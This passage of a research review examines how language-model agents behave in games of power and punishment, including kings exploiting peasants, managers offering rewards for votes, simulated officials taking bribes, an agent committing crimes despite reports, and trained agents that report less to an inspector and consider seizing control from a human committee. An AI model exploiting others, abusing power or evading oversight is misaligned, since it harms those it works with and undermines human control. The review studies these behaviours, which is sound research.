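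The king seems more likely to have followed a rule of thumb, since $15 is an equal share of what the pool can sustain. It may also have limited its take to avoid provoking the peasants. One of o3's bosses gave this instrumental reason for cooperating when it took $9 instead of the $30 it could have taken. It wrote that taking the maximum would earn it only $2.50 more and might lead the workers to take more in later months.

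In round 11, a GPT-4o king wrote that taking $15 had kept the pool stable and maximized long-term payoffs. In round 12, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and that its goal was to maximize its payoff that month. It calculated that each extra dollar raised its payoff by a twelfth of a dollar, and took the larger amount. Borah reports that in all the final-round reasoning from these games, GPT-4o's kings and peasants said they changed strategy because there was no future.

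In round 12, the last round, the king took $75 from the pool instead of nothing, which gained it $6.25 and cost each peasant $18.75. The peasants had already moved and couldn't prevent this, so it is exploitation in the sense used here. Money left in the pool still goes to all four agents in that round, so if the king had been holding back for the peasants' sake, it would have had no reason to stop.

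It still isn't evidence that power changed the king's motives, because many equal groups also took more in the last round. (Borah's tables are inconsistent on this. One shows GPT-5's citizens taking more than an equal share in 8.3% of their moves, or one round in twelve, while another shows no over-extraction by any of the first six models' citizens.) But when four citizens all take $30 in the last round, they hurt one another equally, and each earns $10 instead of the $20 from an equal share. A king that takes more in the last round comes out ahead.

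### Kings that ruined themselves

GPT-4o-mini's kings did far worse than the selfish plan. In one run the peasants left $78. The king calculated that it would earn $26 by taking all of it, $25.75 by taking $75 and $25.50 by taking $72. It chose $72 because this left what it called "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration". Only $6 remained, and the game ended. If the king had taken $18, it would have earned $21 that round and started the next with a full pool.

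Taking $72 of the $78 was a mistake whether the king cared about later months or only the current one. If later months counted, leaving $6 was too little even without the $12 collapse rule, which the king didn't know about, because $6 would have doubled to only $12. The prompts don't give the agents a goal, only a formula for "your payoff this month" and a request for a decision, so a king might reasonably conclude that only the current month counts. In that case it should have taken all $78.

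Borah gave six models separate reasoning tests, each with 50 questions. In one, they had to choose a sustainable catch for a given pool, and GPT-4o-mini got every question right. In another, they had to choose between taking the maximum immediately and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. All six scored between 92% and 96%. They also made almost no errors when calculating how much the pool would regrow.

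Borah concludes from these scores that the dominant agents' behavior caused the collapses, not a failure of reasoning. For the equal groups in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had instead found that most models failed because they could not form and analyze hypotheses about the long-term effects of their actions.

The two accounts can be reconciled. A model that can compare a short-sighted plan with a patient one when a test offers both may not come up with the patient plan when asked only how much to take this month. As king, GPT-4o-mini miscalculated even though it passes a test on the same calculation. It listed payoffs for a single round and never estimated how much it would lose later if the pool ran out.

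Llama-3.3-70B failed slightly differently. After its king took $60 in the first round, the pool grew back to only $30. Each peasant then took $9 and called it a balanced choice, although $9 each was far more than a $30 pool could sustain. The model didn't adjust its idea of a moderate amount to the smaller pool.

Borah's statistical appendix groups Llama-3.3-70B with o4-mini as "always-fragile" and describes both as often collapsing even among equals. The main results contradict this for Llama-3.3-70B, because all its equal groups survived and all its king groups failed, the same pattern as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini.

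### Peasants that took first

A king can't be solely to blame if the peasants took too much before its turn. Borah lists what the peasants left in the first round and describes it as the whole pool available to the king. That can't be right, because the king took more than the listed amount for five of the six models. For o4-mini, the peasants supposedly left $3.00 and the king then took $28.80.

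The models' figures probably measure how far the average peasant's withdrawal fell short of the $30 limit. The human figure beside them, $13.41, is that shortfall in Cox and colleagues' experiment. On this reading, the models' figures agree with the runs that Borah quotes, in which GPT-4o's peasants took $12 each and Llama-3.3-70B's took $15. The table uses this reading to reconstruct the average first round.

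| Model | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $84.00 | $17.40 | $66.60 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $73.20 | $25.80 | $47.40 |
| o3 | $19.80 | $60.60 | $12.60 | $48.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $75.00 | $60.00 | $15.00 |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $39.00 | $28.80 | $10.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $75.60 | $72.60 | $3.00 |

The peasants played by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B left enough for the pool to refill completely, and their kings took most of what remained. o3's peasants took almost the entire sustainable catch before the king moved, and o4-mini's took well over the sustainable amount. GPT-5 fell between these cases. Its peasants took slightly more than an equal share, and its king then took about twice what the pool could spare.

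On average, subordinates first took more than an equal share in round 1.0 for o4-mini, 1.2 for o3 and 1.8 for GPT-5. Their written reasoning suggests that they expected the king to take whatever they left. One o3 peasant argued that because the king moves last and has no limit, the peasant's payoff was a third of what it took, so it should take $30. A GPT-5 peasant wrote that taking the maximum gave it the highest guaranteed payoff in case the king emptied the pool.

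The boss games support fear of the king as an explanation for GPT-5's behavior. Its workers knew that the boss could take at most $30, and they didn't exceed an equal share until round 12. Similarly, people in the human experiment who moved before a boss left about as much in the common pool as members of equal groups did (p = 0.78), unlike those who moved before a king. Fear of the king explains less of o4-mini's behavior, because its workers took too much in the boss games as well, starting in round 1.8 on average.

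The early timing can make fear look stronger than it is. GPT-5's average pool shrank to about $95 after the first round, which lowered an equal share from $15 to just under $12. A peasant that took $15 again would count as over-extracting, even if it was no more afraid than before.

One o4-mini peasant justified its choice with backward induction, the reasoning that leads selfish players to defect throughout a game of known length. The peasant predicted that everyone would take the maximum in every round. Borah calls such pessimism rational and notes that it matches the equilibrium of a single-round game. But SovSim has twelve rounds, and the prediction is wrong if the king is selfish and plans ahead.

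Suppose $84 is left in round 11, and the king expects every peasant to take $30 in round 12. Leaving $60 in the pool loses the king $5 now. The pool then refills to $120, the peasants take $90, and the king takes the last $30, which earns it $10, so it should leave the $60. The same holds in every earlier round, since a king that starts with a full pool can always take at least the last $30.

A peasant can benefit from this even when the other two are greedy. Suppose the other two each take $30 in round 11. If the third also takes $30, the king takes the remaining $30, and the third peasant ends with $10. If the third takes $6, $54 remains, and the king does best to leave all of it. The king then earns $13.50 that round and $6 from the last $18 in the next, or $19.50 in total, compared with $18 from taking all $54 at once. The third peasant earns $15.50 in round 11 and $10 in round 12, or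 $25.50 in total.

So these peasants had little to fear from a selfish king that could plan, although they would have been right to fear one like GPT-4o-mini's. Fearon's declining state attacks because it can't rely on its rival's promises, but a king that can plan doesn't have to promise to preserve the pool, because doing so is in its own interest. The peasants can't be sure how the king will divide each round's catch or what it will do in round 12, but ruining the pool doesn't protect them from either risk.

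### What labels on written reasoning can show

Borah also asked two people to label 360 samples of the agents' written reasoning, taken from the six models, as prosocial (concerned with others or with the joint outcome) or individualistic. Their labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). The table gives the share labelled prosocial for three of the models.

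| Model | Workers | Boss | Peasants | King | King who announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 78% | 87% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 80% | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| o3 | 68% | 83% | 62% | 78% | 14% |

GPT-5's leaders and subordinates both changed their reasoning sharply when a king replaced the boss, which fits how they acted. But the table doesn't support Borah's statement that subordinates reasoned more prosocially than leaders in every model and game. o3's bosses and kings scored higher than its workers and peasants, and GPT-4o's kings scored slightly higher than its peasants. Borah also says that each percentage is based on ten samples, but ten samples with one label each can't produce 68% or 87%.

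A more basic difficulty is that a selfish king with foresight has good reason to write about sustainability. One o3 king took $9 of the $69 left to it, preserving exactly $60, and explained that this maximized its own cumulative payoff over the twelve months. Taking $9 was the best selfish choice, but it also benefited everyone else by keeping the pool healthy. GPT-4o's kings had the highest prosocial score among kings, yet they still took most of the pool when it no longer had a future.

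What agents write can also differ from what they do. GPT-4o's peasants wrote in the final round that their goal was to maximize that month's payoff, which would have meant taking $30. But they exceeded an equal share only once in 180 moves across the five games. Llama-3.3-70B's kings took $60 in the first round, although they wrote about balancing extraction with conservation and 57% of their samples counted as prosocial.

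The labels are more useful for identifying mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's list of payoffs shows that the king was trying to leave something for the future but badly misjudged how much, which would not have been clear from its catch of $72 alone. Reasoning that mentions the peasants' welfare is weaker evidence of concern for them, unless the king also gives up something it could safely have kept.

### Which round to compare with people

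Human kings took about 69% of what their peasants left in the pool, measured by the kings' full withdrawals. On the reconstructed figures, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took about 21% of what their peasants left in the first round, compared with 35% for GPT-5, 74% for o4-mini, 80% for Llama-3.3-70B and 96% for GPT-4o-mini.

A human king had no later rounds to consider, so round 12 is a better comparison than round 1. In round 12, GPT-4o's king took about $75 of the $75 to $84 that its peasants had probably left. By that comparison, GPT-4o, which Borah considers the model closest to people, was greedier than the average person.

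The comparison is still imperfect, because GPT-4o's king had dealt with the same peasants for eleven rounds, while the human kings had never dealt with theirs. Cox and colleagues' 2024 repeated experiment would be a better guide to how people behave in the earlier rounds. Its powerful players also had privileged access to information, so a fair test would have to give the model kings the same access.

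## Agents that cannot be punished

Removing the threat of punishment can reveal an agent's motives only if that threat was keeping the agent cooperative. The threat often matters for people. In one game, each member of a group of four could put up to 20 tokens a round into a shared pot. People gave about 3 tokens in the last round when nobody could punish and about 15 when everybody could. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same game with language models and found that punishment slightly lowered their contributions.

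### Whether the threat mattered to the models

Each token in Teo's pot returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up with 12 more than if it had contributed them, and each other member gets 8 fewer. After seeing the contributions, members can anonymously punish one another, paying 1 token to remove 3 from the member they punish. Every member can punish and be punished, so no agent is ever exempt from punishment while its partners are exposed to it.

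The table gives average contributions in the final round, the tenth, for six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it had contributed.

| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
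| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Every model gave at least 8 tokens without punishment, so none had room to match the human rise of about 12 tokens. But their contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens when punishment was allowed. Three of the model sizes punished generous members more than stingy ones, and only the largest clearly did the opposite. Teo warns that these patterns shifted with the wording of the prompt, and that the program reading the replies recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number.

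A simpler reason why punishment didn't help may be that the models chose how much to give without knowing that anyone could punish them. None of the published prompts that ask for a contribution mentions punishment, and Teo says the published prompts reproduce everything the agents received. If so, the models could have seen fines only as lower earnings in the record of past rounds.

The prompt for choosing whom to punish has a similar gap. It lists the current round's contributions but no earlier fines. Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and concluded that the models don't retaliate. But an agent couldn't have retaliated for a fine it didn't know about.

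Language models can respond to a betrayal they can see. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two copies of Google's Gemini Pro acted as firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that produces x earns x × (15 − total output). If both produce 5, each earns 25 and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If both produce only 3.75, each earns about 28.1. The two agents had settled at 3.75 each by round 5.

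In round 6 the experimenters made one firm produce 5.625, the most profitable output when the other firm produces 3.75. The second firm raised its output to 5, which left the first with 24.6, less than it would have earned by cooperating. The experimenters then cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the second firm went back to 3.75. The second firm earned 32.8 that round, although it could have earned 39.1 by taking advantage of the cut and producing 6.25.

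Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. The forgiveness is clear, since the agent gave up 6.3 to do it. The retaliation is less clear, because both firms started with an output of 5 and the agent may just have returned to it. The agents may also have been prompted to retaliate, since a prompt the team published for another game includes an instruction to "punish them by bidding high in the next round" if opponents exploit the agent. In the last of ten rounds, when its choice could no longer affect later rounds, one agent played its exact selfish best response. Both firms could retaliate throughout, so this experiment also didn't vary whether an agent could be punished.

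### Enforcement at different stages of training

A model trained on a shared reward responded to punishment much as people do. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work as a small company. Copies of the model acted as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and training rewarded every copy for what the whole group achieved. The team then tested checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training, on social dilemmas the model had not been trained on.

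In a public goods game without punishment, the agents contributed 49% of their tokens at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. With a punishment stage, they contributed 94% to 97% at every checkpoint. Removing punishment therefore lowered contributions by about 15 percentage points at step 100 and by more than 60 at step 150. A researcher who tested the agents only at step 100 would have thought their cooperation hardly depended on punishment, although it depended heavily on punishment 50 steps later.

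Agents from every checkpoint gave generously at first. At later checkpoints, contributions fell over the rounds, and in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards nobody contributed anything in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. The experimenters switched punishment on or off for whole groups, so comparing the two conditions shows how much the model's cooperation depended on enforcement, but not how a single agent exempt from punishment would treat partners who could still be punished.

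A stag hunt that Zarov and colleagues ran with the same checkpoints suggests that the drop comes from distrust rather than growing selfishness. The hunt succeeded only if at least six of eight agents chose the stag, while an agent that chose the hare was guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, agents at later checkpoints mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but not self-interest. One agent at step 180 called the stag "a risky bet" because only half the group had chosen it the round before. Such distrust could also make an agent that has not been exploited stop contributing to a public good.

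Greed alone does not explain other results. When agents could spend tokens against a rival team, the share they spent on this fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12%. They kept more for themselves instead, and never gave more than 1% to a pool that helped both teams. In a shared fishery, agents at every checkpoint requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and none reported a neighbor to an authority, although they could.

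Eight crew members had air for only six and could draw lots to decide which two would leave, but nobody enforced the result. The crew never ran out of air in 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, the last checkpoint, it ran out in 2 of 30 runs because most of the agents chosen declined to leave and nobody volunteered in their place.

### Managers that nobody can fine

In the Hierarchical Game of Seyedin and colleagues, only one agent, the manager, can punish others. The manager has a budget for fines and a separate 10 tokens a round for rewards, and each token spent on rewards gives the recipient 3. The workers see only the group's total contribution. Every agent is prompted to maximize its own earnings. Before each election, the current manager defends its record, and the candidates give speeches and may send private offers. Managers may run for reelection and vote for themselves.

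The workers can't fine the manager in any version of the study, so it doesn't compare managers that can be fined with managers that can't. When the manager is fixed, the workers also can't vote it out.

A manager that is exempt from fines is not immune in the sense used here, because the other members can still punish it by withholding their contributions. If all five members contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. A manager that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs gets 45.6 that round, but only 20 in each later round if the others stop contributing. If they stop permanently, a strategy called a grim trigger, a selfish manager should keep contributing as long as it values the next round at least 53% as much as the present one. A worker that stops contributing also risks being fined by the manager.

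Grok 3 went from contributing in 16% of its turns to all of them once it had a manager, but messages alone had nearly the same effect. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager or messages. It contributed in 62% of its turns with messages alone and in 56% to 76% with both. The manager's power to punish may therefore have added little for either model.

It isn't clear how often managers punished workers. In one experiment, Seyedin and colleagues put a manager from one model family over four workers from another, and their table lists no fines or rewards for any of the six pairings. But the same table reports total gains of 1,520 tokens over 20 rounds for a group of Grok workers under a Claude manager, when contributions alone could have produced at most 1,200. The manager probably paid rewards that the table doesn't show.

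Seyedin and colleagues don't report managers' contributions separately, but some of their averages suggest that managers did little free-riding. In one condition, the elected manager had to pay 3 tokens a round for holding the job. Groups made up entirely of Grok agents gave an average of 18.9 tokens per member in that condition. If that average includes the manager, as the study's cooperation rate does, the manager must have averaged at least 14.5 tokens, even if the four workers each gave all 20. In the Gemini groups the average was 19.8, so on the same assumption the manager gave at least 19.

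The threat of losing office is unlikely to explain why these managers contributed heavily when no one could fine them, because a manager that lost the vote would have saved 3 tokens a round. They may have feared that workers would copy them if they gave less, or they may have been keeping to a level the group had agreed on in its messages. The second explanation seems more likely, because Grok averaged 19 tokens in groups that could talk but had no manager. The other models' averages are too low to support any conclusion about the manager.

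When the office instead paid a salary of 5 tokens a round, agents competed for it. The table shows how many times each model privately offered a reward for a vote per 100 agent-rounds (one agent-round is one agent playing one round).

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
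| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Not all of these offers were corrupt. In one that Seyedin and colleagues quote, Claude asks for a vote and promises to "reward those who cooperate", which is what a good manager should do. The offers show agents trying to win or keep power, but an agent that wants power may still use it well. Voters rarely corrected a bad choice. Managers lost 4 of 75 elections, partly because the challengers split the opposing vote, and they never lost in groups made up of one model.

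Another experiment hid who had ordered a punishment. In the open version everyone saw the fines and the manager's reasons, while in the anonymous version a worker saw only that it had lost tokens, though it could guess who was responsible because only the manager could punish. With anonymity, broken promises about contributions rose from 0% to 2.0% of messages for Claude, to 2.4% for GPT-4o and to 4.3% for Grok. They stayed at zero for DeepSeek and at about 21% for Qwen. These rates cover all the agents' messages, so they don't show that managers became less honest when nobody could see what they did. Increases this small could also be chance, since there were only a handful of trials per condition and no estimates of variation.

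*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) uses a similar game in which the leader's budget for fines is an adjustable multiple of a basic amount. When the multiple is zero, the leader cannot fine anyone, and higher multiples let it impose heavier fines. The leader itself can never be fined, so the game varies its power to harm the others but not its immunity. To vary immunity, an experimenter would have to let the others fine the leader in some groups.

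### Corruption in government roles

Agents in a simulated government can abuse their positions in more ways than a manager with two budgets can. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) assigned language models to roles such as a treasury, a central bank, a parliament or a court. The agents wrote down what they wanted to do, and another model, the game master, decided what happened. The study used three kinds of government, which it labels communist, socialist and federal, although none represents a real country. The communist version concentrates power in an executive. The socialist one has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and labor bodies, and the federal one has separate branches and an audit office.

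A third model read the transcripts in segments and looked for abuses of public power for private benefit. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it flagged at least one.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
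| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail under nearly every form. GPT-5-mini and Claude both had their lowest rates under the socialist version. But Claude did worse in the federal version, which has courts and auditors, than in the communist one, so the results don't match how freely officials can escape oversight. Each combination of model and government had 8 to 12 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 10% rate is 0.3% to 44.5%.

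The measure also makes high failure rates easy to reach, because one flagged segment is enough to count a whole run as a failure. If all 28,112 segments belong to the 180 runs in the table, each run has about 156 on average. At that length, if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of innocent segments, about 79% of completely honest runs would fail. In a check against human readers, about 18% of the segments the judge flagged were ones that most readers did not consider corrupt.

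The three governments differ in their number of agents, economies and descriptions as well as their oversight, and the team never varied whether a given official could be audited. The agents also had no payoffs, so it is hard to say what a treasury gained by taking a bribe. It may have been acting out a familiar story about officials. Removing the political labels left GPT-5-mini's behavior broadly unchanged, so the labels can't be the whole explanation, but the roles still could be. The team also tried safeguards, including a charter that banned bribes and collusion. They say these helped in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe failures, and they don't publish separate rates with and without the safeguards.

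### Rules enforced from outside

A partner that can't retaliate may still be safe if someone else punishes on its behalf, as in Vanderschraaf's game of sick workers. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested this in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), using a simulated town of ten Grok agents that could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. The researchers designed the record-keeping system they tested, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

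The experiment compared two ways of enforcing rules. The first punished a crime only if a victim or witness reported it and the report could be proven, either by witnesses or by a signed record of every action. The second blocked the four criminal actions outright. One agent, Anchor, was told in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and it committed most of the crimes. The table gives totals over five runs of each condition.

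| Enforcement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Reports at the police station, witness proof | 267 | 18 |
| Reports at the police station, signed record | 260 | 9 |
| Criminal actions refused | 0 | 0 |
| Reports from anywhere, witness proof | 154 | 28 |
| Reports from anywhere, signed record | 118 | 11 |

The runs with reports from anywhere lasted two simulated days instead of three, so their totals aren't directly comparable with the others. Within each pair, the agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes when a signed record made proof certain. They also read in the prompt that proof was certain, which alone might have been enough to reduce their crimes.

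Punishment did not stop Anchor from committing crimes. When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute this to Anchor's profile, since Anchor treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning. But the punishments were too rare to deter even a calculating agent. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, so crime would lose an agent influence on average only if more than 38% of crimes led to punishment. Even with the signed record, only about 31% did.

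Punishment from outside also depends on somebody reporting the offence, and the informant may suffer for it. In the runs with a police station, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them. Avalon-M1-Mini became less willing to report as training went on. In one test, its agents could report concerns to an independent inspector, petition a human committee, or take control away from the committee. At step 50, every run included at least one report to the inspector, but from step 100, at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or a petition to the committee. None of the 2,400 agents took control, although most considered it.

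Having the system refuse the action avoids these difficulties. Like the $30 limit on bosses in SovSim, it works whether or not anyone is willing to retaliate. But it doesn't change the agents' motives. In the eight runs where the system refused every criminal action, it blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. In one run where the rules allowed a small quota of each crime, agents used up their quota of intimidation and turned to punching. Rules of either kind also protect only those who are subject to them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models could choose each round to join a group without sanctions.

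In all these runs, one honest program blocked the crimes or judged the reports. In the last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed that program, divided the ten agents among three organizations, and let one organization, which included Anchor and three other agents, run the platform. This host was honest in some runs, but in others it let its own agents' crimes through, erased them from the log, and filed false reports against the other organizations' agents.

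The cheating host made four agents unpunishable and gave them actions that the others did not have. Of these studies, it comes closest to varying the immunity of some agents while their partners can still be punished. Both changes applied from the first hour, so the comparison is between groups of agents, not between the same agents before and after a switch. Nobody told the four agents, and their prompt still included the claims that the system refused criminal actions and that the record would prove any reported crime.

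Anchor committed 71 crimes over five runs, and the platform upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed. Under an honest host, the platform refused all 69 attempts by agents, so there were no crimes. Under the cheating host there were 77 attempts, counting Anchor's 71 crimes and 6 refused attempts by others. Anchor seems to have tried about as often as before, but succeeded. It committed 39 of its crimes against its own colleagues, so it wasn't exploiting its position on behalf of its organization.

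The three agents that shared Anchor's exemption committed no crimes. Any attempt would have succeeded, so they must never have tried, and they never discovered that they could get away with it. Their good behavior is therefore not a sign of restraint, and neither is that of the neural networks that never learned what the bow of light could do.

The agents on the weaker side responded very differently from the peasants in SovSim. They didn't retaliate or propose expelling any of the host's agents. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. A shared record that the other organizations checked themselves protected them against the same cheating. Five runs with this record had no crimes and no false convictions.

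Outside rules can replace a partner's retaliation, but only if whoever enforces them can't cheat. Otherwise, the enforcer is the one who can't be punished. In this study, the host cheated by following a script the experimenters wrote, so no language model had to decide whether to abuse that position.

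## Agents that can leave the group or the reach of punishment

Being able to leave helps whichever side has the option. In the earlier example, an immune player cooperates only part of the time with a weaker partner who always cooperates. The weak player can get 1 a round by defecting, so the immune player has to cooperate in at least a third of the rounds to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner. If the weak player could leave and earn 2 a round elsewhere, that share would rise to two thirds, and the immune player's highest possible average would fall from 4.33 to 3.67. If the strong player can leave instead, its partner loses whatever leverage it had, because the strong player can defect, collect 5 and leave.

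### The price of a new partner

Suppose an agent defects against a cooperative partner in every round, and each time pays a search cost, c, to find another cooperative partner for the next round. It earns T − c a round, while an agent that stays and cooperates earns R. Cooperation therefore pays at least as well only if

c ≥ T − R,

which is 2 with the payoffs used throughout. Patience doesn't matter here, unlike in the threshold for a grim trigger, because both incomes are the same in every round. If c is 1, the agent that keeps moving is ahead by 1 in the first round and by 1 more in every round after that.

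The search may instead take time. An agent that has to sit out a round after each defection alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round. Defecting is then no better than cooperating if the discount factor is at least 2/3.

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) studies players who can leave after any round and whose new partners know nothing about their past. A population that cooperates from the first round of every partnership can't last, because "defect-and-run" players do better in it. One defence is for everyone to begin each new partnership by defecting. With the paper's payoffs, one such round isn't enough. A runner then alternates between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but it gets the 5 first and so comes out ahead when later payoffs are discounted. With two such rounds, cooperating is at least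 as good as running if the discount factor is at least 0.62. This is the same threshold as for a partner who punishes for two rounds and then forgives, because a runner who escapes its old partner faces an equivalent punishment at the start of the next partnership.

In simulations by Graser and colleagues, the option to leave increased cooperation. Averaged over a wide range of settings, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, though the exact figure depends on which settings are included. Players who leave defectors and stay with cooperators end up with partners much like themselves. However, everyone in these simulations could leave, so the results don't show what happens when only the stronger player can.

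Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove a related result for agents that learn from reward. If half the population always cooperates, half always defects, and pairs stay together only when both players cooperated, a player that cooperates has a 75% chance of a cooperative partner in the next round, compared with 50% if it defects. These better odds make up for what the player loses by cooperating if the benefit of a cooperative partner is large enough. When pairs always stay together or always split up, a player's choice has no effect on whom it meets next, and the population ends up defecting. These learners can't retaliate within a pair, because each has a fixed chance of cooperating during an episode.

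The opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds. Under it, a defector has only a 25% chance of meeting a cooperator next, while a cooperator has a 50% chance. So forcing defectors to stay together can help as much as letting cooperators stay together. Neither rule lets the agents decide whom to play with, but *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) had already simulated selfish learners that chose their own partners, and cooperation emerged among them too.

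Shared records of past conduct make running less attractive. Suppose a new partner knows the agent's history with probability q and defects when it does. An agent that runs then has an expected payoff of 5 − 4q a round before subtracting the search cost c. Cooperating is at least as good as running if c ≥ 2 − 4q, which holds even with no search cost once half of the potential partners know the agent's history.

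How widely news of a defection spreads is therefore important. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), a language-model agent decides after an interaction whether to gossip about its partner and then chooses a listener, so at first only one other agent may hear about a defection. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents change partners after every step, but gossip is public, so a defector has far fewer uninformed partners to move to.

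### Members who leave and are replaced

A threat to leave deters exploitation only if the stronger agent would lose more from the departure than it gains from the exploitation. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) analyzes groups that share a fixed cost of 1 a round and let a leader make their decisions. The leader can take 0.4 a round from a member for five rounds, after which the member leaves and everyone else's share of the cost rises. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, a leader who exploits one member of a group of seven gains about 1.96 and later loses about 2.26 through its larger share of the cost. In a group of eight, the later loss is only about 1.70, so the leader comes out ahead. The calculation assumes that nobody replaces the departed member.

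In each of the team's ten simulation runs, GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, played all 30 agents. The rules forced exploited members to leave, but leaders could recruit others, and agents that had left could later get the chance to return. After the first five rounds, members were being exploited 52.9% of the time in runs that began with everyone under one leader, and 42.2% of the time in runs that began with independent agents. In the runs that began with one leader, members as a group ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed on their own.

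Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave 1,988 of the leaders' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol chose to exploit additional members in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In the cases where only Sol chose to exploit more members, Luna mostly cited the higher costs it would face after members left, while Sol mostly cited how soon others would replace them. Sol may therefore have exploited more because it expected to lose less, not because it cared less about the members. However, the explanation a model gives may not be the real reason for its choice.

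Agents in these runs had no opportunity to exploit anyone until they became leaders, so their conduct as leaders can't be compared with any earlier restraint. The rules also made exploited members leave, so the runs don't show whether a language model would choose to leave when exploited.

### Choosing the group without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents choose between sets of rules instead of between partners. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, members can then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another, and each token either adds 1 to another member's earnings or removes 3. The other group has no sanctions. (The reported earnings make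 sense only if its members also received the extra 20 tokens, so joining the sanctioning group seems to have brought no bonus.)

If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute everything, each has 32 tokens before sanctions. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything has 47.4, a gain of 15.4, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it.

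The table compares the models with people in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, on which the design is based.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final periods) | near 0% (final periods) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
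| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less than any of the other models, and most chose the sanctioning group less often. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

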